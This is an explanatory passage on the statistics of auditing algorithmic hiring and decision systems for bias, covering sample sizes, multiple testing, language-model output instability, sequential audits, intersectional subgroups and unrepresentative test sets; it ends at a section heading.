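The maker of the hospital software could check it on 3.7 million patients. But an outside auditor may have to pay for every query or negotiate for every record, so she needs to work out in advance how many cases will be enough.

### Sampling error and power

Suppose a system accepts exactly half of the women it assesses. An auditor who draws 100 of them at random will probably not find exactly 50 acceptances. The typical distance between the acceptance rate she finds and the true rate is the standard error, √[p(1 − p)/n], where p is the true rate and n is the number of cases. Here it is 5 percentage points. About 95 percent of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so she will usually find a rate between 40 and 60 percent. Halving the error takes four times as many cases, so with 400 women the range narrows to between 45 and 55 percent.

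When she compares two groups with n cases each, both samples contribute error, and the standard error of the gap is √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n}. She then has to choose a significance level and a level of power. The *significance level* is the risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. At the usual 5 percent, she reports a gap only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. *Power* is the chance of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists. The observed gap varies around the true one, so it passes that bar 80 percent of the time only if the true gap is another 0.84 standard errors above the bar. The true gap therefore has to equal 2.80 standard errors. Squaring 2.80 (before rounding) and solving for n gives:

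n per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

To tell a selection rate of 50 percent from one of 40 percent, she calculates:

1. The two variances add up to 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49.
2. The squared gap is 0.10² = 0.01.
3. The number per group is 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01 = 385. The z-test for adverse impact, which pools the two groups' rates, needs slightly more, so she should plan for about 390.

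To tell 2 percent from 1.6 percent, she needs far more:

1. The variances add up to 0.0196 + 0.0157 = 0.0353.
2. The squared gap is 0.004² = 0.000016.
3. The number per group is about 17,300.

The impact ratio is 0.8 in both examples. The second needs 45 times as many cases because its squared gap is 625 times smaller but its variance is only 14 times smaller. An auditor therefore needs a large log of decisions to test a system that rarely selects anyone.

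Statistical power matters most when an audit finds no gap. With 100 cases per group, an auditor would have about a 30 percent chance of detecting the gap between 50 and 40 percent, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the system is fair. She should report the smallest gap she could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran did this in their tests of how language models rank candidates. An earlier study of charitable aid had found penalties of up to 0.067 positions for minority claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran could not rule out a penalty of that size from their first hiring sample, in which the estimated gap for Black-named candidates ranged from −0.15 to +0.20 positions. They needed another 12,000 candidate placements to reach their bound of about 0.05 positions. They could exclude only gaps larger than 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty of 0.067 positions could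 have gone undetected there.

### Adjusting the calculation to the audit

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a general version of the formula that allows for groups of different sizes and for a tolerance, the gap a regulator is willing to accept. Only the part of the gap above the tolerance counts. If the true gap is 10 points, a tolerance of 5 points quadruples the number of cases needed, to about 1,540 per group.

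Error rates need more cases than selection rates do, because they are calculated from only some of the people in each group. A false negative rate, for example, includes only people who have the trait the algorithm is meant to detect. Distinguishing a false negative rate of 20 percent from one of 30 percent takes about 290 such people per group. If one person in ten has the trait, the auditor needs about 2,900 people per group.

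Matched pairs need fewer cases. The calculation depends on D, the share of pairs in which the two applications receive different decisions:

number of pairs = 7.85 × (D − gap²) ÷ gap²

In the earlier example of 400 matched pairs, 9 percent of pairs were discordant and the gap was 3.5 points. Detecting that gap with 80 percent power takes about 570 pairs, or 1,140 applications. With two unpaired groups, it would take more than 3,100 applications per group. The 400 pairs did produce a significant result, but an auditor who planned for 400 would have been relying partly on luck.

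### Why the number of possible inputs does not matter for an average

An application form with 20 questions and ten possible answers to each can produce 10²⁰ different applications, so an auditor who tests 4,600 of them covers almost none of the input space. If she is estimating an average over a stated population, a company would be wrong to object that this low coverage makes her results meaningless.

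Suppose that she draws applications at random from those the system receives. Each draw has the same chance p of being one that the system accepts, whether there are a thousand possible applications or 10²⁰. Her results behave like tosses of a weighted coin, and the precision of her estimate depends on how many times she tosses it. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, makes this exact. The chance that the rate in a sample of n differs from the true rate by ε or more is at most:

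2e^(−2nε²)

To estimate a rate to within two percentage points with 95 percent confidence, she sets this equal to 0.05, with ε = 0.02, and solves for n:

n = ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × 0.02²) = 3.689 ÷ 0.0008 ≈ 4,600

The formula does not include the number of possible inputs. That number matters only when the sample is a substantial share of the population, in which case the auditor needs fewer draws. Serfling (1974) tightened the bound for sampling without replacement. For a population of 10,000 cases, his version reduces the number of draws to about 3,160. If the population has only 1,000 cases, the auditor can test them all and have no sampling error.

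Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it holds for any true rate and any sample size. The usual normal approximation gives about 2,400 draws for the same precision when the rate is near 50 percent. Two points is not always precise enough; if the system selects about 2 percent of applicants, for example, an error of that size could hide any disparity. The auditor also needs a separate sample for each group. With two samples of 4,600, the auditor can be at least 90 percent confident that neither rate is off by more than two points, and therefore that the estimated gap between the groups is off by no more than four.

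The guarantee holds only if the draws are random, independent and from the right population, and the system stays the same during the test. If the auditor fills in the 20 questions at random, 4,600 forms will accurately measure how the system treats random forms, but most of those will describe people who do not exist. Applications from the same few job postings are not independent, so 4,600 of them contain less information than 4,600 independent ones. If the vendor updates the model halfway through, her estimate will mix results from the current model with results from one that is no longer used. Even an accurate average reveals little about rare failures, which can be serious for the people they affect.

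### Small groups and combinations of attributes

Small groups often fail the four-fifths rule by chance. Suppose a system selects half of everyone, regardless of group. In a group of 20, it has a 13 percent chance of selecting seven or fewer, which puts the impact ratio below 0.8 if the comparison group is large. In a group of 200, the chance of falling below 0.8 is about 0.2 percent. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) therefore proposes a test that adapts to group size. It uses a standard significance test for large groups. That test relies on an approximation that fails for small numbers, so very small groups get a Bayesian calculation that produces a range of plausible gaps.

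An auditor who can choose her sample should take more people from a small group than its share of the population. Singh and colleagues show that the best split is in proportion to each group's standard deviation, √[p(1 − p)], where p is the group's rate. For rates of 50 and 40 percent, the standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.49, so she should sample the two groups almost equally. If the smaller group makes up 5 percent of applicants and she draws from all applicants at random, she needs about 3,970 people to detect the gap, compared with 770 if she samples each group separately.

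Testing combinations of attributes requires many more cases. Six ethnic groups, two sexes, four age bands and two categories of disability make 96 combinations, and testing 385 people in each would take almost 37,000 cases. Some combinations may have fewer than 385 people among all the system's applicants, and adding more attributes soon makes it impossible to test every subgroup.

### Testing many positions at once

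An auditor who tests many positions needs to correct for the fact that some gaps will look significant by chance alone. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the positions she flags.

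Suppose she tests ten positions and calculates a p-value for each, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one she observed. She sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank ÷ 10 × 0.05. The table shows the six smallest, and the other four are all above 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Below its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
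| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.030 | No |

The fourth position is the last one whose p-value is below its limit, so she flags it and every position above it in the list, including the third, even though its p-value is slightly over its own limit. She would have flagged six positions without a correction and only two with Bonferroni's. The 5 percent guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and also under some common forms of dependence.

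The correction can change an audit's conclusions. Bommasani and colleagues found that pymetrics' software had an adverse impact on Hispanic applicants in 6.1 percent of 748 positions before the correction and in 0.8 percent, or about six positions, after it. They add that the uncorrected figures may be just as relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. A regulator can tolerate more false alarms when deciding whom to investigate than when making an accusation.

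A position that passes the test may still be unfair. Bommasani and colleagues tested positions with as few as 30 applicants from a group. If 30 Black and 300 white applicants apply for a position and the software recommends 60 percent of the white applicants, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about 26 points. Correcting for hundreds of tests lowers that chance further.

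### Answers that vary between runs

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models answer identical requests differently. The researchers gave a model descriptions of 16 fictitious patients and ran each one ten times. The model took a different action in 8.7 percent of the comparisons between two runs. The figure was 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the researchers had given the model no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, so an auditor has to measure the noise in the system she is testing.

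She also has to be careful how she uses that measurement. If a model accepts an application with probability p₁ under one name and p₂ under another, the expected share of pairs with different decisions is:

average share of changed decisions between identical runs + (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose the probability of success is 55 percent under the first name and 45 percent under the second. Two runs under the same name would give different decisions 49.5 percent of the time, and two runs under different names 50.5 percent of the time. The ten-point bias raises the share of changed decisions by only one point, so an auditor who compared the two shares would probably conclude that names did not matter. The direction of the changes shows the bias much more clearly, because only the first name succeeds in 30.25 percent of pairs and only the second in 20.25 percent. McNemar's test uses this difference.

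An auditor can test for an average gap across many applications with one run per application, but she needs repeated runs to measure the effect on a particular application. Random variation between runs still increases the number of pairs she needs to test for the average gap. If it raised the share of discordant pairs in the 400-pair example from 9 to 15 percent without changing the gap, she would need about 950 pairs instead of 570.

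Some of the noise is avoidable. Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it produce the most likely next word each time. This eliminated the disagreements in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but repeated runs of a model they reached through an online service still disagreed in 2.3 percent of comparisons. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39 percent of the noise in their main model. However, if an employer runs its model once per applicant at a higher temperature, its system is noisier than one that uses either method, and the auditor should test the system as the employer uses it.

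Repeating a single prompt also cannot show how a model would respond to different wording. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models about 200 stereotypes using 401 prompt templates. Answers changed 6.3 percent of the time across three identical requests and 10.5 percent across three equivalent wordings. With the same number of queries, bias scores from a single template were off by 10.6 points on average, compared with 1.9 points when the queries were spread at random across the templates. If employers write their own prompts, an auditor gains more from varying the wording than from repeating it.

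### Stopping early

An auditor paying for each query may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. She cannot run an ordinary significance test after each batch and stop at the first significant result, because each extra test raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten equally spaced tests at the 5 percent level, that risk is about 19 percent.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a test that lets the auditor check the results as often as she likes. She starts with an imaginary $1 and bets part of her money on each pair of results before seeing them. If she bets that the system favours men, she gains when it accepts the man and rejects the woman, loses when it does the reverse, and breaks even otherwise. If the system is fair, she cannot expect to profit, and her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5 percent. If she reaches $20,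 she can stop and report discrimination.

This flexibility can make a real gap harder to detect. In the 400-pair example, 25 pairs favoured the white name and 11 the Black name. An auditor who staked a quarter of her money on the white name each time would finish with 1.25²⁵ × 0.75¹¹, or about $11, which is not enough for a significant result, although McNemar's test on the same data was significant. Chugg and colleagues improve on this by adjusting the stake as results arrive. On credit and census data, their method usually detected real gaps sooner than repeated ordinary tests with a correction for the number of looks. The expected number of cases is still roughly proportional to one over the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

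Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed a test that can also stop early with a finding of compliance. They set a tolerance of 5 points and a maximum of 4,000 queries. The procedure is:

1. Put a fixed pool of cases in random order and query the next one.
2. Find the pair of group rates that best fits the results so far, first among pairs with a gap above 5 points and then among pairs with a gap of 5 points or less.
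3. Stop and report a violation if the first pair makes the results at least 16 times as likely as the second does.
4. Stop and report compliance if the second pair makes them at least 4.75 times as likely as the first does.
5. Otherwise continue. If the queries or the cases run out, report that the audit was inconclusive.

They tried this on models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, comparing results for men and women over 20 runs. When the gap in selection rates was 17 points, the audit reached the correct answer every time after an average of 191 queries. When the gap was 9 points, it took an average of 2,349 queries and was correct in 75 percent of runs, with the rest inconclusive. The audit was least conclusive when the gap was close to the tolerance. For one model with a gap of 7.5 points in true positive rates, 80 percent of runs were inconclusive.

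A fixed test was correct every time on that last model, but it could not have been wrong. It used all 3,362 cases in the pool, and the researchers had defined the correct answer by the gap in that same pool.

The method assumes that the system does not change, that the auditor knows each person's group and that the pool represents the population she cares about. Its stopping thresholds come from a simpler test and do not guarantee a particular error rate for this method. In one setting it wrongly reported a violation in two of 20 runs. An auditor whose finding may end up in court would be safer with the betting test or a fixed sample.

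### Choosing the most informative queries

The auditor can also save queries by choosing cases that are likely to be informative. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed such a method for language models that give each case a score. They measured how often the model scored a random positive case above a random negative one, and compared that figure between two groups. Their method, called BAFA, works as follows:

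1. Query a small starting sample that includes both groups.
2. Train two small stand-in models whose scores come close to all the answers so far. Train one to make the gap between groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible.
3. Treat the two gaps as the ends of a range for the true gap, and stop if the range is narrow enough.
4. Otherwise query the cases on which the stand-ins disagree most, and repeat from step 2.

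For a classifier of hateful comments that the researchers had deliberately biased, BAFA needed 144 queries to reduce the average error to 0.02, while random sampling within groups needed 5,956. A more realistic test used GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, to infer people's occupations from short biographies. There BAFA needed 340 queries and random sampling needed 1,748. When an average error of 0.05 was acceptable, the numbers were closer, at 148 for BAFA and 212 for random sampling.

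Hartmann and colleagues knew the true gap, so they could see when the average error had fallen far enough to stop counting. A real auditor doesn't know the gap and would have to rely on the range from step 3. In the biography test, that range contained the true gap only 33 to 37 percent of the time, depending on how BAFA chose its queries. The misses were small, about 0.01 on average, but an auditor cannot present such a range as a 95 percent confidence interval. For the comments, the range contained the true gap at least 95 percent of the time, probably because the stand-in models resembled the classifier more closely.

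BAFA also requires the correct answer and the group for every case in a pool of about 50,000, which an auditor of a hiring system would rarely have. Repeatedly training the stand-ins takes a lot of computing power, so the method makes sense only when queries are expensive or limited. Because BAFA chooses cases by how informative they are, they are not a random sample, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the result. An auditor could use BAFA to decide which systems or groups deserve attention, then draw a random sample to measure the gap she reports.

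## What untested inputs leave unknown

A random sample of 4,600 applications can show how often a system accepts people, but it leaves nearly every possible application untested. Kroll and colleagues argue that no amount of testing can therefore make an observer certain how the system will treat an untested case. Their argument invalidates some of the conclusions people draw from audits, but not all of them.

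### The case against relying on tests

An application form with 20 fields of ten possible values each can be filled in 10²⁰ ways. Testing them all at a million queries a second would take 10¹⁴ seconds, or about three million years. One more such field would raise that to about 30 million years, a kind of growth computer scientists call *combinatorial explosion*. Real forms often have even more possible inputs, because an income can take thousands of values and a covering letter can contain almost anything.

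An auditor also learns little from one input's result about other inputs, even very similar ones. The program that rejects anyone with an employment gap of more than two years accepts an applicant with a 24-month gap but rejects her with a 25-month gap. An auditor who tried gaps of 6, 12 and 18 months would never see a rejection. A language model's output can even change in response to differences that should not matter, such as the equivalent wordings that Gan and colleagues tried.

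Someone can also hide a rule on purpose. A *back door* is code that changes a program's behaviour only when it receives a special input known to an attacker. Kroll and colleagues cite one in Juniper's network security products, which experts had reviewed. They also describe how a tax agency's program could single people out by adding weight to returns from taxpayers of one sex who live in one postcode and were born in one month. If one taxpayer in 10,000 lives in that postcode, about one in 240,000 fits all three criteria, and 10,000 random tests have about a 4 percent chance of including such a person.

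Even a test that reveals a difference may not explain it. If a program accepts one applicant and rejects another, its developers may have written a special rule for one of them. The two may also belong in different categories for a good reason, or the program may overreact to small changes. This objection is weaker against experiments because they can isolate a cause. Kroll and colleagues accept that the 2015 experiment on Google's advertisements isolated one, but object that it could not show whether the result held beyond the study's data.

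*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

No checker can always determine whether a program ever discriminates. For any calculation, someone could write a program that runs the calculation and then, if it finishes, accepts every man and rejects every woman. This program discriminates only if the calculation finishes, so a checker that always worked could determine whether any calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this in every case.

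Kroll and colleagues conclude that an observer can be certain a system has some property only if its designers built it to guarantee that property, for example through mathematical verification.

### What a sample can show about an average

Many audits do not need certainty about every input. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, express different legal requirements as formulas, which makes the difference easy to see. With η as the amount that the law tolerates, a limit on the gap between two groups is:

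|average decision in group 1 − average decision in group 2| − η ≤ 0

A limit on the worst treatment that anyone receives is:

largest harm over all inputs − η ≤ 0

One untested application barely affects an average, but it could be the one that suffers the largest harm.

A random sample can therefore support a claim that the average gap is small, no matter how many inputs remain untested. The impact ratio depends on the same kind of average, so an employer could not dismiss evidence of disparate impact because the auditor tried only a few of the possible inputs.

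### Gaps hidden in combinations of attributes

An average can conceal people whom the system treats very badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a program that accepts only Black men and white women. With 100 applicants of each kind, it produces these results:

| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
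| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares men with women, and then Black with white applicants, can find no gap even when an algorithm disadvantages a combination of the two attributes, such as Black women. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, and they found that standard machine-learning methods can produce similar violations on real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that, in later experiments, common methods for removing bias often equalised results for each attribute separately but left substantial gaps for combinations. In the pymetrics records, few positions showed adverse impact on women as a whole, but many showed it on Black women.

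To remedy this by testing every combination of attributes, an auditor would have to test a great many subgroups. If she records ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether someone is over 40 or has a disability, then for each attribute she can require a yes, require a no or ignore it. That gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possibilities, or 59,048 subgroups after excluding the one that ignores every attribute and so describes the whole population.

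The table shows what she could learn about these subgroups from a random sample of 10,000 people. It assumes that each attribute divides the population in half independently of the others, and that the system accepts about half of everyone. The last column gives the gap in acceptance rates between a subgroup and everyone else that an ordinary significance test at the 5 percent level would have an 80 percent chance of detecting.

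| Attributes specified | Number of subgroups | Average members in the sample | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5,000 | 3 points |
| 2 | 180 | 2,500 | 3 points |
| 5 | 8,064 | 313 | 8 points |
| 7 | 15,360 | 78 | 16 points |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | Over 40 points |

After correcting for 59,048 tests, a gap in the larger subgroups would have to be roughly twice as large for the auditor to detect it. In the smallest subgroups, she could not detect a gap of any size. If she sampled ten people from each of the 1,024 smallest subgroups, a fair system that accepts half of everyone would, on average, reject all ten people in one subgroup by chance. She could not tell that subgroup from one that the system always rejects.

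*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the term *resolution limit* for the point at which sampling error exceeds the gap an auditor is trying to measure. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a "no-power zone" in which a subgroup has too few members for any test to reject the assumption of fairness. Both works are partly a response to the opposite mistake of treating every gap in a small subgroup as real. Retraining a model to remove gaps that are only noise can make it less accurate without making it fairer.

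To prevent this, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a score called the *significant excess*, which counts only the part of a gap that sampling error cannot explain. Suppose a system accepts half of all applicants but only 7 of 20 in one subgroup. The gap is 15 points, but an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval runs from 36 points below the average to 6 above it. Because the interval includes zero, the score is zero. If the system accepted 700 of 2,000, the gap would still be 15 points, but the interval would run from about 17 to 13 points below the average and the score would be 13. The score helps a developer decide which gaps to fix, but the zero for the subgroup of 20 is not evidence that the system treats its members fairly.

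Kearns and colleagues deal with small subgroups by giving them less weight. They multiply the gap between a subgroup's acceptance rate and the overall rate by the subgroup's share of the population, and require the result to stay below a limit:

share of population × |subgroup's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

With this weighting, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, although the number of subgroups grows exponentially. An auditor can estimate, for each of the 59,048 subgroups, the share of applicants who both belong to it and are accepted. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,300 cases are enough to get all the estimates within two percentage points at once, with 95 percent confidence, compared with 4,600 for a single estimate.

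But most of these subgroups make up less than two percent of the population, so the system could reject everyone in one of them and stay within the two-percentage-point limit. If the subgroup made up one 1,024th of the population, the weighted gap would be only 0.05 percentage points, even though almost 1,000 of every million applicants would have no chance of acceptance.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) also warns that this measure becomes uninformative when there are many attributes. It instead uses Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, the largest difference between any subgroup's share of the people accepted and its share of the people rejected. An auditor can estimate this from fewer cases, but it is also insensitive to very small subgroups. The subgroup that the system always rejects would make up none of the people accepted and about 0.2 percent of those rejected,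 a difference of only 0.2 percentage points. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) explicitly excludes the smallest subgroups because equal results in a tiny sample do not guarantee equal treatment in the population.

### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

A computer can check 59,048 subgroups in moments, but 30 yes-or-no attributes would define about 200 trillion. Kearns and colleagues show that an auditor can search for a badly treated subgroup by treating the audit as a prediction problem:

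1. Collect each person's protected attributes and the system's decision, leaving out everything else about them.
2. Train a simple model to predict the decision from those attributes alone.
3. If it predicts better than a constant guess would, examine the subgroup that the model has singled out.

In the gerrymandering example, neither race nor sex alone predicts who is rejected. A model that predicts rejection for Black women and acceptance for everyone else is right 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for always predicting acceptance. This improvement shows that Black women are a subgroup worth examining. Because the auditor tries many subgroups and keeps the one with the most extreme gap, she should measure that gap again on people outside the data she searched.

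The search can miss a badly treated subgroup. Kearns and colleagues proved, under assumptions then standard in complexity theory, that no efficient method can always find one, even among subgroups defined by simple combinations of attributes. In practice, ordinary learning methods often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case, and the researchers used fast regression methods to search crime data with 18 protected attributes. Finding no badly treated subgroup is encouraging but does not prove that none exists.

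An auditor also cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable subgroup, because the people a program misjudges are themselves a subgroup, and the program is wrong about all of them. She therefore has to define the subgroups before she sees the results. She can then support a limited conclusion, for example that no subgroup on her list with at least 1,000 members in the sample has an acceptance rate more than ten percentage points below everyone else's.

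### What ten thousand clean tests prove

A company may want to claim that its system mistreats no one. Suppose that an auditor runs 10,000 random tests, each of which would reveal mistreatment if it occurred, and finds none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that she cannot rule out with 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

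(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

An auditor who runs 10,000 tests has a 5 percent chance of missing a failure that affects about 0.03 percent of people. If the system makes decisions about a million people, that failure could affect 300 of them. For a failure that affects one person in a million, the auditor would need about three million tests to have the same 5 percent chance of missing it.

Random testing cannot rule out a single failure unless it covers nearly the whole population. If the system mistreats one person on a list of a million, an auditor who tests people from the list at random has to test 950,000 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding that person.

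A cleverer test might seem to offer a way out, but Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, show why that is unlikely without further assumptions. They studied a different problem, which is how to check that a learning algorithm is *stable*, meaning that leaving out one training example rarely changes its predictions by much. The tester can train the algorithm repeatedly but cannot read its code. Let α be the highest acceptable chance of approving an unstable algorithm, δ the highest acceptable rate of large changes, and m the number of full-size training runs that the tester can afford. For an algorithm that never produces a large change, the chance that any valid test approves it is at most:

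α ÷ (1 − δ)ᵐ

With α at 5 percent, a perfect algorithm is not guaranteed approval until m reaches about 3 ÷ δ, which matches the simple calculation for clean tests. If the tester insists on a rate of exactly zero, even a perfect algorithm has at most a 5 percent chance of approval, however many times she trains it. The result concerns training algorithms that may use randomness, so it is only an analogy for an audit of a finished system. But it suggests that the obstacle is the lack of assumptions about the program, and that choosing better queries would not remove it.

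The law can decide who bears the risk of untested inputs. Cen and Alur compare the auditor's starting assumption to a legal presumption. If a regulator presumes that a system complies, a company that allows only ten tests will probably pass, because ten tests are unlikely to expose a rare failure. If the regulator presumes that the system does not comply and tolerates failures in 0.1 percent of cases, the system has to get through about 3,000 tests without a failure. That rule gives companies a reason to allow more testing, though the tests still cannot establish that the system never fails.

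### Where the argument goes too far

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every possible program, but an auditor usually has only one program to examine, so the theorem adds less to the argument than it appears to. If that program accepts a finite number of inputs and always returns an answer, trying every input will settle the question. A form with six fields of ten values each has a million versions, which an auditor could test in one second at a million queries a second. For the form with 20 fields, the obstacle is computing time rather than Rice's theorem, because testing every version at that rate would take three million years.

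The theorem also applies to methods that read a program's code, so it is not a reason to prefer code review to testing. Kroll and colleagues recognise this and propose writing programs in a form that makes a proof possible. They also accept that testing can establish particular facts about restricted kinds of program.

If an analyst can show from the code that a program treats a whole class of inputs identically, she needs to test only one member of the class. Suppose she finds from the code that a screening program considers only whether an employment gap exceeds two years. With two tests, one on each side of the limit, she can then determine what it does with every application, even if 10²⁰ different applications are possible.

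A weaker kind of structure can also help. A lending program is *monotonic* in income if raising an applicant's income, with everything else unchanged, never turns an acceptance into a rejection. If the form divides income into ten bands, an auditor can find the lowest acceptable band with four queries by starting near the middle and halving the remaining range each time. By repeating the search for the same applicant under a different name, she can identify every income band in which the name would change the decision. This takes eight queries in total, whereas trying each band under both names would take 20.

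An auditor can infer even more from one test when the program is monotonic in every field. Suppose each of the 20 fields runs from 1 to 10, and raising a value never turns an acceptance into a rejection. If the program accepts a form with a 6 in every field, it must also accept all of the roughly 95 trillion forms on which every value is 6 or more. Those forms make up only about a millionth of the input space, so the auditor would still need many well-chosen tests to map the program's decisions.

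An auditor has to know that a program has a structure, such as monotonicity, before she can rely on it. A thousand tests in which a higher income never hurt an applicant would not prove that the program is monotonic, because an untested input could still break the pattern. A developer can build a scoring model to be monotonic and show how, but there is no comparable guarantee for a language model that reads free text. Kroll and colleagues' argument is therefore much stronger against audits of language models than against audits of simple scoring rules.

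### Bias that begins outside the code

Kim agrees that testing every input is not feasible. But she argues that proofs about the code cannot replace checks on outcomes, because bias often comes from outside the code.

She tests this claim against two of the technical remedies that Kroll and colleagues describe. In one, an employer randomly selects and hires a few candidates whom its model would have rejected. If the model underrates women because of biased historical data, the new employees' performance should expose the mistake, and the developers can correct the model.

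That works only if the employer measures performance fairly. Suppose it hires 100 men and 100 women at random, and 60 in each group do the job well, but biased supervisors give good ratings to 60 men and only 45 women. The experiment will make women look like weaker candidates. Kim points out that an employer can also measure the wrong thing, such as strength in a job that depends more on dexterity. Harassment or a lack of mentoring may reduce women's actual productivity, and then even accurate measurements will carry that disadvantage into the model.

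Random selection is also hard to carry out. Supervisors must not know which employees the employer chose at random, because knowing could affect their ratings. If most applicants are unqualified, most random hires will perform poorly and may reinforce the original bias. To use this method, a parole board would have to release randomly chosen prisoners.

The other remedy is to require that a system give similar people similar chances of each outcome. A developer can sometimes prove that a model satisfies this rule, but only after someone has defined "similar" as a formula. An employer might reasonably judge similarity by leadership and teamwork. If managers recognise leadership more readily in men, a man and a woman who lead equally well will have different scores. The system can then treat them differently without breaking the rule, and the proof will still be correct.

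Kroll and colleagues give the example of a social network that looks for fake accounts by flagging names that no one else has. This works fairly well for European names, which combine a limited number of first names and surnames. But some cultures, including many Native American ones, value unique names, so the program will wrongly flag more of their members. Proving that the program never uses ethnicity would not reveal this harm. To find it, someone would have to compare how often the program flags real people from different groups.

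The two sides agree more than their criticisms of each other suggest. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that verifying a program against its specification does not show that the specification is lawful or wise. They write that fairness depends on context and often needs review after a system has made its decisions, and they recommend combining such reviews with safeguards in the design. Kim grants that an audit alone cannot explain a gap, and considers designing systems to avoid discrimination "by far the preferable practice". The two sides also disagree about whether the law lets an employer correct a system after an audit finds a disparity.

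## When the tested cases differ from the people affected

A random sample shows how a system treats the population the sample came from. If the system is used on a different population, the auditor's estimate can be precise but wrong for the people affected.

Suppose a screening program receives two types of application. Type A applications come from people with conventional careers, and the program selects 60 percent of those from group 1 and 60 percent of those from group 2. Type B applications come from people with career breaks or foreign qualifications, and the program selects 50 percent of those from group 1 and 30 percent of those from group 2. The auditor's test set is 90 percent type A, because those applications were easier to obtain, but only 20 percent of actual applications are type A.

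| | Group 1 selected | Group 2 selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A alone | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Type B alone | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Test set (90% type A) | 59% | 57% | 0.97 |
| Deployment population (20% type A) | 52% | 36% | 0.69 |

The program is the same in every row, but group 2's rate is 57 percent in the test set (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30) and 36 percent in actual use (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30) because the mix of cases differs. A larger test set with the same mix would only give the auditor a more precise estimate of 0.97.

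### Reweighting the results

If the auditor knows the real mix of cases, she can correct her estimate by giving each test case a weight:

weight = type's share of the deployment population ÷ type's share of the test set

With 1,000 test cases from each group, 900 of type A and 100 of type B, the calculation is:

1. Each type A case gets a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.222, and each type B case gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8.
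2. In group 1, the program selected 540 type A and 50 type B cases. Their weights add up to 120 + 400 = 520 out of 1,000, or 52 percent.
3. In group 2, it selected 540 type A and 30 type B cases. Their weights add up to 120 + 240 = 360, or 36 percent.
4. The corrected impact ratio is 0.36 ÷ 0.52 = 0.69.

The corrected estimate is much less precise because it depends mostly on 100 cases in each group. The standard error of group 2's rate rises from 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 16-point gap runs from about 5 to 27 points. The 1,000 cases are equivalent to about 155 cases drawn from the real population. An auditor who learns the real mix before testing should collect more type B cases instead of relying on weights afterwards.

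Reweighting fails if the test set has no cases of a certain kind, because there are no results to reweight. Suppose that 20 percent of real applications are type A, 70 percent are type B, and 10 percent are a third type that the auditor never tested. At the extremes, the program might accept all applications of the third type from either group and none from the other, so the true impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.91. Only tests of the third type would narrow that range.

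An auditor can also overlook a kind of case within a category she tests. If all her type B applicants have career breaks but half of the real ones have foreign qualifications instead, her weights will look correct and her answer may still be wrong.

### Convenient and invented cases

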